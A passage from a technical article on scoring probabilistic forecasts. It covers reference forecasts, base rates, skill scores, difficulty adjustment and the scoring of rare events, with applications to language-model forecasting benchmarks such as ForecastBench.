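- **Calculate a skill score for each group and average them.** This gives every question's group the same importance, while the previous method gives more weight to groups whose outcomes are uncertain. Suppose half of the questions have a base rate of 2.5% and the forecaster has no skill on them, and the other half have a base rate of 50% and the forecaster has a skill of 0.5. The average skill is 0.25, but the previous method gives 0.46, because nearly all of the reference's error comes from the second half.
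- **Change the event so that all groups have the same base rate.** Instead of asking whether the temperature will be above zero, for example, an evaluator can ask whether it will be above that island's median. This may not be what the user wants to know.

Pooling places with different climates also raised the measured skill of real forecasts by a large amount. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States with the equitable threat score, a skill measure for yes-or-no forecasts. The score was 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they sorted places into six groups by how often it rained heavily and averaged the groups' scores.

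They also recommend scoring a forecaster who knows only the base rates and making sure the result is zero before scoring anyone else, which takes almost no effort.

### The same error in AI benchmarks

Question sets for language models mix groups that differ far more than the two islands do. ForecastBench, for example, has two templates for conflict questions. Suppose that 45% of the questions about exceeding the recent average resolve Yes, compared with 1% of those about exceeding it tenfold, and that there are equal numbers of each. A program that ignored the country and simply forecast the rate for each template would have an apparent skill of 0.27 against the pooled base rate of 23%.

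*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* includes a reference forecast that uses no language model. For market questions it repeats the market price, and for dataset questions it gives the base rate for the data source and type of question. On the dataset questions, this reference had a Brier score of about 0.17, which is a skill of 0.30 against a constant forecast of 50%. The paper's own forecasting system scored about 0.14, a skill of 0.44, so a table of base rates could account for about two thirds of the system's apparent skill. The system's skill against the table was 0.20, which is lower but is a better measure of what the language model and its searches added.

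Market questions have the same problem, though less visibly, because many of them are nearly settled when forecasters see them. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Anyone who follows the news can tell the near-certain events from the near-impossible ones, and scoring against a pooled base rate counts this as skill. Using a separate base rate for each topic wouldn't help much, because each topic contains both kinds of event. The market price is a better reference forecast for these questions.

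### Base rates for one-off political questions

A rain gauge's record gives the climatology for its station. For a political event, the evaluator has to choose a reference class, the set of past events to count as similar.

Take the question of whether a coalition government that has just lost one of its partners will fall within six months. An evaluator might go through the country's records in half-year periods and get these counts, which are invented:

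| Reference class | Cases | Government fell within six months | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All governments | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| Coalition governments | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Coalitions that had just lost a partner | 8 | 5 | 63% |

All three rates are correct, and this government belongs to all three classes. If a model gives a 65% probability that the government will fall, and it does, the model's squared error is 86% lower than that of the 8% reference but only 13% lower than that of the 63% reference. One question can't show skill against either reference, but over a hundred questions, the choice of reference class could determine whether the model looks highly skilled or ordinary.

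The narrowest class seems the most relevant, but it has only eight cases. If those were independent draws from a long-run rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 24% to 91%. A broader class gives a more precise estimate from less relevant cases. Other countries would provide more cases, but the evaluator would then have to decide whether an Italian coalition in 1975 resembles a Dutch one in 2026.

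No statistical rule settles which reference class to use, because the evaluator is also deciding how much knowledge to take for granted. Using the third class requires knowing that a partner left the government. If the evaluator also takes into account that an election is due, that the remaining parties are polling badly and that the budget vote is next week, no past cases are left, and the reference is another person's forecast.

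The evaluator can write down a rule for choosing the class before anyone knows the outcomes, and apply it to every question. The rule might be to use the narrowest class with at least 30 cases, which here gives 15%. The evaluator can then repeat the calculation with broader and narrower classes. If the model shows skill against all of them, the choice of class matters little. If it shows skill only against the broad one, that skill may come only from identifying which class each question belongs to.

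When a reference class contains no events, 0% is too extreme a base rate. A common fix is to add one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event. If none of 20 similar governments fell, this gives 1 in 22, or about 5%.

### Taking the base rate from the test itself

Many evaluators skip the historical record and use the share of Yes outcomes in the test as the reference forecast, as in the formula at the start of this section. No forecaster could have known that share in advance. It is also the constant forecast that best fits those outcomes, so it makes the reference look too accurate and the forecaster less skilled.

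With $n$ independent questions, the reference's expected error is $1 - 1/n$ times what it should be. This hardly matters with 500 questions and one base rate. But splitting the questions into groups, which corrects the pooling error, may leave few questions in each. With five per group, the reference's error is on average a fifth too small, and a forecaster who knew every group's true base rate would get a skill of about −0.25 instead of zero.

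Hamill and Juras recommend estimating base rates from a long independent record, or from the test questions other than those being scored. In a group of five questions, the second method averages the outcomes of the other four. This keeps a question's own outcome out of its reference forecast, but an average of four outcomes is a poor estimate and makes the reference's expected error a quarter too large. The forecaster who knew the true rates would now appear to have a skill of 0.20. Neither method works well in such small groups. Merging groups with similar rates, or finding older questions of the same type, is better.

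Using the test's own base rate also means that reporting true beliefs no longer gives exactly the best expected skill score. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the skill score stays proper if the base rate comes from other data, because the forecaster's Brier score is then divided by a fixed number. If the base rate comes from the test, the divisor depends on the outcomes. Errors then lower the skill score more when the share of Yes outcomes is close to 0% or 100%, so a forecaster can raise its expected score by adjusting its probabilities to do better in those cases.

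For example, if ten independent events each have a true chance of 30%, a forecaster who gives them all the same probability gets the best expected skill score by announcing about 27%. This calculation excludes the cases where all or none of the events happen, because the skill score is then undefined. The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows.

### The market price as a reference

Using a market price as the reference forecast avoids the choice of a reference class, because traders have already put a probability on the specific event. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov do this in their Alpha Score, which is the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's on the same questions. A forecaster who copies the market price therefore always scores zero. If the market price implies 60% and the forecaster gives 80%, the Alpha Score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 if the event happens and 0.36 − 0.64 =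 −0.28 if it doesn't.

The Alpha Score is a difference, while the skill score is a ratio. The difference stays strictly proper as long as the forecaster can't influence the price, and it doesn't become extreme when the reference's error is close to zero. Its drawback is that it doesn't show the relative size of an improvement. A gain of 0.02 is a tenth of the market's error if the market scores 0.20, but half if it scores 0.04.

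Subtracting the market's score ranks forecasters who answer the same questions in the same order as the plain Brier score, because the same number is subtracted from each. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, confirmed this on 25 ForecastBench rounds. An Alpha Score of zero means a forecaster did only as well as the market price, so the score also shows whether even the top-ranked forecaster beat a number anyone could look up.

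A forecaster can have a negative Alpha Score and still know something the market doesn't. Suppose the price is 50% on every question, and a forecaster says either 95% or 5% and is on the right side 70% of the time. Because the forecaster is overconfident, their Brier score is 0.2725, worse than the market's 0.25. But someone who moved the price to 70% or 30% in the forecaster's direction would score 0.21. Vaticinus Research therefore measures how much adding the forecasts to the price improves the fit to the outcomes. This is a better test of new information, but it is very noisy. When the researchers split the questions in half at random and ranked the forecasters on each half, the two rankings correlated at only 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. They use the measure to compare whole groups of forecasters, not individuals.

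### Other forecasters as a reference

Where there is no market, an evaluator can compare a forecaster with the other people or models answering the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the Brier score of a local crowd forecast, which is the median of the last 11 forecasts by different people. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average Brier score of all the systems in the test. It also reports results separately for easy and hard questions, counting a question as hard if the systems' average forecast was uncertain. Counting a question as hard because most systems got it wrong would sort the questions by their outcomes.

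Such comparisons also discourage forecasters from choosing easy questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that under a plain average, someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly, because an honest answer has an expected score worse than 0.16. Subtracting the crowd's score removes the incentive to skip hard questions, but forecasters still have reason to skip questions on which the crowd knows more than they do.

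Metaculus uses logarithmic scores for its comparisons. Its head-to-head score compares two forecasters or teams. If A and B give probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ to the outcome that occurs, A's score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

If A gives an event a probability of 80%, B gives it 60% and it happens, A gets 29 points. If it doesn't happen, A loses 69 points, because A gave that outcome 20% and B gave it 40%. An average of 10 points means that A typically gave the actual outcome a probability about a tenth larger than B did.

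The peer score extends this to a whole field of forecasters. It is in effect the average of one forecaster's head-to-head scores against all the others. If three people forecast 80%, 60% and 40% and the event happens, their peer scores are 49, 6 and −55. The scores on each question add up to zero, so a score of zero means average accuracy for that field. Metaculus normally averages the peer score over the time a question is open, but its bot tournaments use the spot peer score, which counts only the forecast standing when the question closes.

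Peer scores from different tournaments aren't comparable, since they measure each forecaster against the others who entered. If a weak bot joins, everyone else's score goes up. The combined forecast of Metaculus users has an average peer score of 14.8, measured against those users. Several bots scored higher than that in the spring 2026 tournament, but they were competing with other bots, including dozens that Metaculus itself ran on models of varying quality. Their scores don't show that they would have beaten the users' combined forecast.

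### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Most of the reference forecasts discussed so far work best when all forecasters answer the same questions. This is impractical for a benchmark that runs for years, because a model released in 2026 can't make live forecasts about 2024. In the test reported in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores.

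ForecastBench deals with this by estimating each question's difficulty and subtracting it:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{Brier score} - \text{question's difficulty} + \text{average difficulty}$$

For dataset questions, it estimates difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats the score of forecaster $f$ on question $i$ as a sum:

$$B_{fi} = a_f + d_i + \text{noise}$$

Here $a_f$ measures how bad the forecaster is and $d_i$ how hard the question is. The model finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Suppose there are two equally large sets of questions, and only forecaster B answered both:

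| Forecaster | Brier score, 2024 questions | Brier score, 2026 questions | Plain average | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | – | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| C | – | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

B's scores suggest that the 2026 questions were harder by 0.10. A did 0.02 better than B on the older set, and C did 0.03 better than B on the newer one. Adjusting for difficulty therefore puts C ahead of A, although A has a much better unadjusted average.

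The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B was unlucky on the 2026 questions by 0.02, the adjustment makes C look 0.02 better than it should. Superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions, so its ranking relative to the superforecasters was extrapolated through other models. Good Judgment raises the same objection to later comparisons in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is correct. The luck of any one model matters less when many models link the question sets.

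On the leaderboard open to outside systems, ForecastBench sets the difficulty of a market question to the squared error of the market price. The market half of the score is the Alpha Score, apart from its sign and the added constant. ForecastBench takes the price from the day the forecasts are due, ten days after the price that forecasters see in the question. On 3,175 questions, Dominus found Brier scores of 0.077 for the newer price and 0.084 for the older one. A forecaster that only copies the price it sees therefore scores slightly worse than the market.

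Both methods assume that a harder question adds the same amount to everyone's score. Dominus tested this for market questions and found that when the market's error rose by 1 point, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.67. Forecasters therefore look better relative to the market on questions where the market's error was large, and a test with many such questions will overstate their skill. For the superforecasters, correcting for their mix of questions changed the score by only 0.0006.

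The Forecasting Research Institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true order it knew. Dominus gives the rank correlations between the true order and the order under each score:

| Score | Rank correlation with the true order |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

The simulation is good evidence against ranking forecasters by plain averages when they answered different questions. It is weaker evidence that the adjusted ranking of real systems is 0.91 accurate, because that figure depends on how closely the simulated questions and forecasters resemble real ones.

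### The Brier Index

ForecastBench publishes its results on another scale, the Brier Index, introduced by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

$$\text{Brier Index} = (1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}) \times 100$$

Perfect forecasts score 100, a constant 50% scores 50, and forecasts that are certain and wrong every time score 0. The square root undoes the squaring in the Brier score, so the index is in ordinary probability units. A forecaster with an index of 70 did as well as someone who gave 70% to every event that happened and 30% to every event that didn't. This doesn't mean that 70% of the forecasts were right, since someone who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to the others would be on the right side of 50% every time and have an index of 51.

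The original post also said that the index was strictly proper, because it always ranks Brier scores in the same order. Kučinskas and colleagues had to withdraw this claim in March 2026, after two readers pointed out the mistake. With a single question, the square root turns the squared error into the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance then expects an index of

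$$100 \times (0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3) = 58$$

from saying 70%, but $100 \times 0.7 = 70$ from saying 100%. Exaggerating pays.

The mistake was to assume that a forecaster who minimizes the expected Brier score also maximizes the expected index. The index uses a square root, and the average of a square root is generally not the square root of the average. The difference matters only when luck can change the Brier score a lot. In the corrected post's example of ten independent questions, each with a 70% chance, the best forecast is very close to 70%. ForecastBench scores models on hundreds of questions, so the difference should be even smaller there.

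The error didn't affect the ranking of the Brier scores either, because ForecastBench averages the scores and then takes the square root. Taking the square root for each question before averaging would rank forecasters by their average distance from the outcomes, which rewards exaggerated forecasts no matter how many questions there are.

Averaging the index over two kinds of question, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* does for market and dataset questions, can also change how systems rank. A system with Brier scores of 0.04 on one kind and 0.16 on the other has indexes of 80 and 60, which average 70. A system that scores 0.09 on both kinds also has an average index of 70, but its average Brier score is better, at 0.09 compared with 0.10.

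The index also magnifies differences between good forecasters. Lowering the Brier score from 0.10 to 0.09 adds 1.6 points to the index, compared with 1.0 point for lowering it from 0.25 to 0.24. Kučinskas and colleagues extended a linear trend in past results to estimate when language models would match superforecasters. Switching to the index moved their estimate from March to May 2027, although the underlying forecasts were the same.

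Comparing index values from different dates can mislead even more. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty back before taking the square root, and that average changes as questions resolve. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6. Dominus showed that their score relative to the market had stayed the same and that the index fell because the average difficulty rose.

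### The same forecasts against different references

The choice of reference can turn a success into a failure. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on a set of questions of which 29% resolve Yes. The group and market scores below are invented:

| Reference | Its Brier score | Model's skill score | What a positive score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 50% | 0.250 | 0.40 | The model does better than someone who knows nothing |
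| Base rate of all the questions | 0.206 | 0.27 | It can tell some likely events from unlikely ones |
| Base rate for each type of question | 0.170 | 0.12 | It knows more than the type of question |
| Market price | 0.140 | −0.07 | It is more accurate than the traders |

Someone without access to a market price might still find this model useful, but a trader would do worse by replacing the price with the model's forecasts. Persistence would be a useful row to add if most of the questions were about whether a situation will continue.

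Peer scores and difficulty-adjusted scores can show a buyer which model is better, but even the best-scoring model may forecast worse than a table of base rates. Developers who publish a skill score should therefore report the reference forecast's Brier score and the source of its probabilities, so that readers can see how hard the reference was to beat.

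## Scoring forecasts of rare events

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps tried to forecast tornadoes, usually twice a day, in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who split the Brier score into its components, later wrote a history of the experiment. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, puts the results in one table:

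| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

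Finley's forecasts were still useful. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings but only 0.85% of his other forecasts, so a tornado was 33 times as likely after a warning. If he had issued those two frequencies as probabilities, his Brier score would have been 0.0153. A constant forecast of the base rate, 1.8%, scores 0.0179, so his skill score would have been 0.14. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got the same figure in 1885 from his own formula, which is algebraically equivalent.

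Both Brier scores look almost perfect, and they differ by only 0.0026, which is too small to notice in a test that also contains ordinary questions.

### How an average Brier score hides skill

Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about even-chance events and 50 about events with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the others. A second forecaster knows only the base rate of the rare events but has some skill on the even-chance ones:

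| | Brier score, rare events | Brier score, even-chance events | Average Brier score | Average of the two skill scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Second forecaster | 0.0475 | 0.15 | 0.099 | 0.20 |

The second forecaster has the better Brier score, although the first predicts every rare event without a false alarm. Perfect forecasts improve the score on a rare question by at most 0.0475 on average, while moderately better forecasts on an even-chance question improve it by 0.10.

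Averaging the skill scores reverses the order. *Ensemble verification and extreme events* (Ferro, 2017) recommends skill scores for comparing forecasts of different events for this reason. But 50 questions with a base rate of 5% yield only 2.5 events on average. There is an 8% chance that they yield none, in which case the skill score against the sample's own base rate is undefined.

The logarithmic score gives rare events more weight than the Brier score does. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) starts from the general result that every smooth proper score for yes-or-no events amounts to a choice of how heavily to weight errors at each probability level. The Brier score weights all levels equally, while the logarithmic score gives level $t$ a weight of $1/(t(1-t))$, which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%.

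Neither score treats a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate alike. If the true chance is 1%, these are the expected penalties, compared with an honest forecast:

| Forecast | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

The Brier score penalizes the overestimate 100 times as much as the underestimate, and the logarithmic score penalizes it five times as much. A hospital preparing for an epidemic would probably want a score that penalizes underestimates more. Parulekar and Liu designed a proper score that lets the evaluator choose which error to penalize more. They used it to compare ways of estimating how often small language models produce particular rare outputs, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The best method depended on the evaluator's choice, and a method that tended to overestimate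 did better when underestimates were penalized more. However, they could score each estimate against the true probability, which is unknown for events such as wars.

### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Suppose the true chance of an event is 1% on every question, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 0.1%. When the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.9801 and 0.9980, so the first forecaster's score is lower, and therefore better, by 0.0179. When it doesn't happen, the second forecaster's score is better by 0.000099. One event therefore offsets about 181 questions without one.

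Suppose each of 50 independent questions has a 1% chance of resolving yes, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 0.1%. There is a 61% chance that no event happens, in which case the 0.1% forecaster gets the better score despite being wrong. With any number of questions, the 1% forecaster gets the better Brier score only if events happen more than 0.55% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, the break-even frequency is 0.39%. If one event happens in 200 questions, the 0.1% forecaster therefore gets the better Brier score and the 1% forecaster gets the better logarithmic score. The observed frequency of 0.5% is slightly closer to 0.1% in absolute difference, but closer to 1% in ratio, since it is half of 1% and five times 0.1%.

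To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (at the usual 5% level), an evaluator needs thousands of independent questions. The number depends on how large the average advantage is compared with its variation from question to question, by a formula that the next section explains:

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage per question | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
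| Standard deviation of the advantage | 0.00179 | 0.230 |
| Questions needed | about 3,800 | about 2,100 |
| Events expected among them | 38 | 21 |

For rare events, the number of events that occur matters more than the number of questions. If each question's event had a true chance of 1%, a leaderboard with 500 questions would contain only about five events.

Showing that a forecast of 0.1% is too low takes far fewer questions than comparing its score with another forecast's. If 0.1% were right, two or more events in 300 questions would have a probability of only 3.7%. If the true chance is 1%, two or more will happen 80% of the time. Comparing scores takes more questions because the event has to happen clearly more often than the break-even rate, not just more often than 0.1%. An evaluator who mainly worries about forecasts that are too low should therefore test for this directly as well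 as comparing scores.

Often nothing happens at all. If each of $n$ independent questions has a chance $p$, the probability of seeing no events is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an event doesn't occur in $n$ trials, the 95% upper limit for its chance is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 questions without an event, the evaluator can rule out chances above about 1%. Ruling out chances above 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions without an event. No country used a nuclear weapon in war in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, so if the risk was constant and the years were independent, the upper limit is about 3.7% a year. That record is consistent with an annual risk of either 3% or 0.01%.

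The rule also works when the probabilities differ from event to event. If a forecaster's probabilities are right, the events are independent, and the probabilities add up to 3 or more, the chance that none of the events happens is at most 5%. Seeing none happen is therefore fairly good evidence that the forecaster's probabilities are too high, even though no single forecast looks wrong.

### Judging forecasters only by disasters

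With so few events, people may look only at the disasters that happened and ask who predicted them. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) notes that economists who had predicted the 2007–08 financial crisis became known for superior foresight. It also describes the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over their failure to warn the public, though the scientists later won their appeal. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the more everyday example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, which quickly leads people to ask whether the forecast had predicted the demand.

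If only the disasters count, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. The Brier score on those questions is $(1-p)^2$, which is best at 100%. Giving disasters extra weight, while still counting the other cases, is a milder version of the same mistake. Suppose the evaluator multiplies the squared error by 10 whenever the event happens. A forecaster who believes that the chance is 1% then expects a score of

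$$10 \times 0.01\,(1-p)^2 + 0.99\,p^2,$$

which is lowest at about 9%. Exaggerating ninefold pays.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal forecaster knew everything that anyone could have known in advance, the second always gave the long-run average, and the third, whom they call the extremist, added 2.5 to the ideal forecast. These are the mean squared errors:

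| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's overall score is ten times worse than the ideal forecaster's, but the extremist scores better on the extreme outcomes. This happens when the outcomes are hard to predict. If the ideal forecaster can predict most extremes, the extremist scores worse on those too.

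This also happened with real data on US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. Of four statistical models, the one with the best overall scores scored worse than the simplest model in the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth. A list of AI breakthroughs that forecasters failed to predict has the same flaw if it leaves out breakthroughs they considered unlikely that didn't happen.

An evaluator can safely select cases by the forecast instead of by the outcome. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir, 2012) suggests checking calibration when the forecast probability of an extreme event was high, as long as the selection does not depend on what happened. For a language model, the evaluator could take every question to which it gave less than 2%, add up those probabilities, and compare the total with the number of events that happened. Doing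 the same for forecasts above 20% would show whether the model's warnings are reliable.

### Scores that emphasise extremes

Evaluators can also learn about extremes from forecasts of quantities, such as wind speed or the number of deaths in a war. If a forecaster gives a whole distribution, the evaluator can calculate the probability that deaths exceed 1,000, 10,000 or any other threshold. The usual score for such forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the Brier scores for every threshold. A threshold-weighted version counts only the thresholds above some level, or gives them more weight. It remains proper because the evaluator chooses the weight for each threshold in advance, without regard to the outcome.

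In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, counting only the thresholds in the top 5% restored the correct ranking. The ideal forecaster scored 0.018, the long-run average 0.019 and the extremist 0.575 (lower is better). The score clearly separated the extremist from the other two, which were almost tied.

*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) compares the threshold-weighted score with another version that evaluates only the forecast of how severe an extreme event would be if it happened. That version can't distinguish a forecaster who gives the event a 1% chance from one who gives it 50%. The paper recommends the threshold-weighted score, among others, for evaluating forecasts of dangerous weather.

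However, weighting doesn't add evidence. When Lerch and colleagues drew 100 observations from a distribution with frequent extremes, raising the threshold made the weighted scores more likely to favour a forecaster who had underestimated those extremes. If no observation exceeds the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above it, so the forecaster who put the least there gets the best score, which is the same advantage the 0.1% forecaster had.

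Weighted scores also don't generally need fewer observations than ordinary scores. A classical theorem shows that when one of two forecast distributions is the true one, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to all of the data. This is almost the same as comparing their ordinary logarithmic scores. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were often worse than the ordinary logarithmic score at identifying the better forecaster. Weighted scores are most useful for describing where a forecaster does well.

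Developers can also use weighted scores in training. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, found that doing so improved the calibration of forecasts for extreme wind speeds but worsened it for more common outcomes.

A yes-or-no question has only one threshold, so a score can't weight some thresholds more than others. Ferro recommends an ordinary proper score, such as the Brier score, for these questions.

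### Hit rates and false alarms

Weather services often judge warnings by two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of events that the forecaster warned about, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of non-events that the forecaster warned about. Finley's $H$ was 28/51, or 55%, and his $F$ was 72/2,752, or 2.6%. In 1884, C. S. Peirce proposed scoring forecasts by $H - F$, which gives Finley 0.52.

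As events become rarer, both rates usually fall towards zero, and so does the difference between them. This makes it hard to tell whether a forecaster is bad at predicting extremes or is doing as well as anyone could. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, propose comparing the logarithms of the rates instead:

$$\text{EDI} = \frac{\ln F - \ln H}{\ln F + \ln H}$$

The extremal dependence index (EDI) is 0 for random warnings and 1 when the hit rate is 100%. If the hit rate falls from 40% to 16% as the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the index stays at about 0.67, because it measures how quickly the hit rate falls compared with the false-alarm rate. Ferro and Stephenson looked at 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the rainfall threshold for an event, the hit rate fell towards zero, but an earlier version of the index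 settled near two thirds.

The index depends only on the two rates, so it doesn't change just because one year has more storms than another. According to ECMWF, the European weather centre, researchers have used a symmetric version of the index to verify rain forecasts from ECMWF and the UK Met Office.

The index has serious limits for language models. It applies only to yes-or-no warnings, so the evaluator has to convert probabilities into warnings, which loses information. Ferro and Stephenson recommend first setting the warning level so that the forecaster warns as often as the event happens, but the score then doesn't reflect any general tendency to exaggerate. Finley's index of 0.72 is calculated without this adjustment, and he warned about twice as often as there were tornadoes. The index is also undefined if there are no hits. With ten events and a hit rate of 50%, the hit rate alone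 has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

A relative operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at a range of warning levels, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose one. The evaluator first counts only the highest probabilities as warnings, then lowers the level step by step and plots a point at each step. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 if every event received a higher probability than every non-event.

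The ROC curve shows how well forecasts separate events from non-events, but not how well calibrated they are. Dividing every probability by ten leaves the curve unchanged. A forecaster who always says 1% and one who always says 0.1% both have an area under the curve of 0.5, so the area doesn't show which is better calibrated.

A forecaster can have a good ROC curve even when nearly all of its warnings are false. In Finley's tornado forecasts, 72% of warnings were false. If tornadoes had occurred in only 0.1% of cases, the same hit and false-alarm rates would have made 98% of warnings false. An evaluator should therefore also report the share of warnings that were followed by an event.

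### Pooling similar events

The most direct way to get more events is to ask the same question about many places and periods. If each of 190 countries has a 1% chance of a coup in any year, 20 years of forecasts provide 3,800 questions and about 38 coups. That is enough to distinguish the 1% forecaster from the 0.1% forecaster by Brier score. This calculation assumes that countries and years are independent, but coups may come in waves.

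A pool also tests only whether the forecasts are right on average. If half of the countries had a risk of 1.9% and the other half 0.1%, a forecaster who said 1% for all of them would look perfectly calibrated. Mixing countries with different risks also repeats the pooling error, this time by inflating the area under the ROC curve.

ForecastBench's questions about tenfold increases in conflict events already form such a pool. If half of the roughly 50 conflict questions in each round use that template, a year of rounds contains about 650 of them. At a base rate of 1%, six or seven would resolve Yes. Collecting 3,800 such questions would take nearly six years, which is longer than any language model stays in use.

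### Wrongly recorded outcomes

Mistakes in recorded outcomes, called label noise, do little harm to scores on even-chance questions but can badly distort scores on rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when a language model determines outcomes by searching the web. They also note that Polymarket has repeatedly recorded mistaken or disputed outcomes.

Suppose 1,000 questions each have a true chance of 0.1%, and the evaluator records the wrong outcome 1% of the time. About one event happens, but the evaluator records about 11, ten of them in error. A forecaster who correctly says 0.1% for every question gets an average logarithmic score of −0.077, while one who says 1.1%, eleven times the true chance, gets a better score of −0.060. This happens because strictly proper scores reward honest forecasts of what the evaluator will record, which here differs greatly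 from what will happen.

Forecasters can protect themselves by avoiding extreme probabilities. Paleka, Goel and colleagues work out how far they should go if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and a share $\eta$ of outcomes is wrong. Under the logarithmic score, the best limits are $t$ and $1-t$, with

$$t = \frac{2\eta}{1+2\eta}.$$

If 2% of outcomes are recorded incorrectly, a forecaster should never give a probability below 3.8% or above 96.2%. Staying within these limits improves the average score by only 0.0008, because few questions in such a set have extreme probabilities. In the example with 1,000 rare events, raising the forecast from 0.1% to 1.1% improves the average score by about 0.016, or 20 times as much. A developer who tunes a model on rare events with incorrectly recorded outcomes will therefore teach it to overstate small risks.

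A rare-event test has few Yes outcomes to check. The expert in the study by Bosse and colleagues needed 13 minutes per question. At that rate, reviewing all 11 Yes outcomes in the example would take less than two and a half hours and would remove nearly all of the errors.

Some events never enter the record, and reviewing the Yes outcomes won't find them. Finley complained that the more than 800 stations reporting to him were too few to cover his districts, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. An evaluator can look for missed events by checking a random sample of the No outcomes. Checking only those that the forecaster thought likely to be Yes would be unfair, because any correction would improve the forecaster's score.

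### Low-probability forecasts by language models

Few studies have directly tested language models on catastrophic risks. Merrill and colleagues come closest with their study of measles, hyperinflation and a strategy game. The more capable models set the upper end of their long-range forecasts too high, which overstated the chance of extreme values. Brier scores at a single threshold missed this, so the researchers recommend also using a score with no upper limit.

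The way a system produces its probabilities can also distort small risks. Suppose a developer runs a model 50 times, has it answer yes or no each time, and reports the share of yes answers. The smallest probability above zero that this system can report is 2%. Ferro gives the equivalent case in weather forecasting, where a service runs a simulation 50 times. If an event happens 1% of the time, the service gets the best average Brier score from simulations that never produce the event. A model that said yes at random in 1% of runs would match the event's true frequency, but the noise from having only 50 runs would worsen its score. Ferro's correction subtracts the expected effect of this noise:

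$$(\bar{z}-x)^2 - \frac{\bar{z}(1-\bar{z})}{m-1},$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the share of runs that predict the event, $m$ is the number of runs and $x$ is the outcome. With this correction, the best model is the one whose runs predict the event as often as it happens. Systems that average stated probabilities don't need it in this form, since a single run can answer 0.1%.

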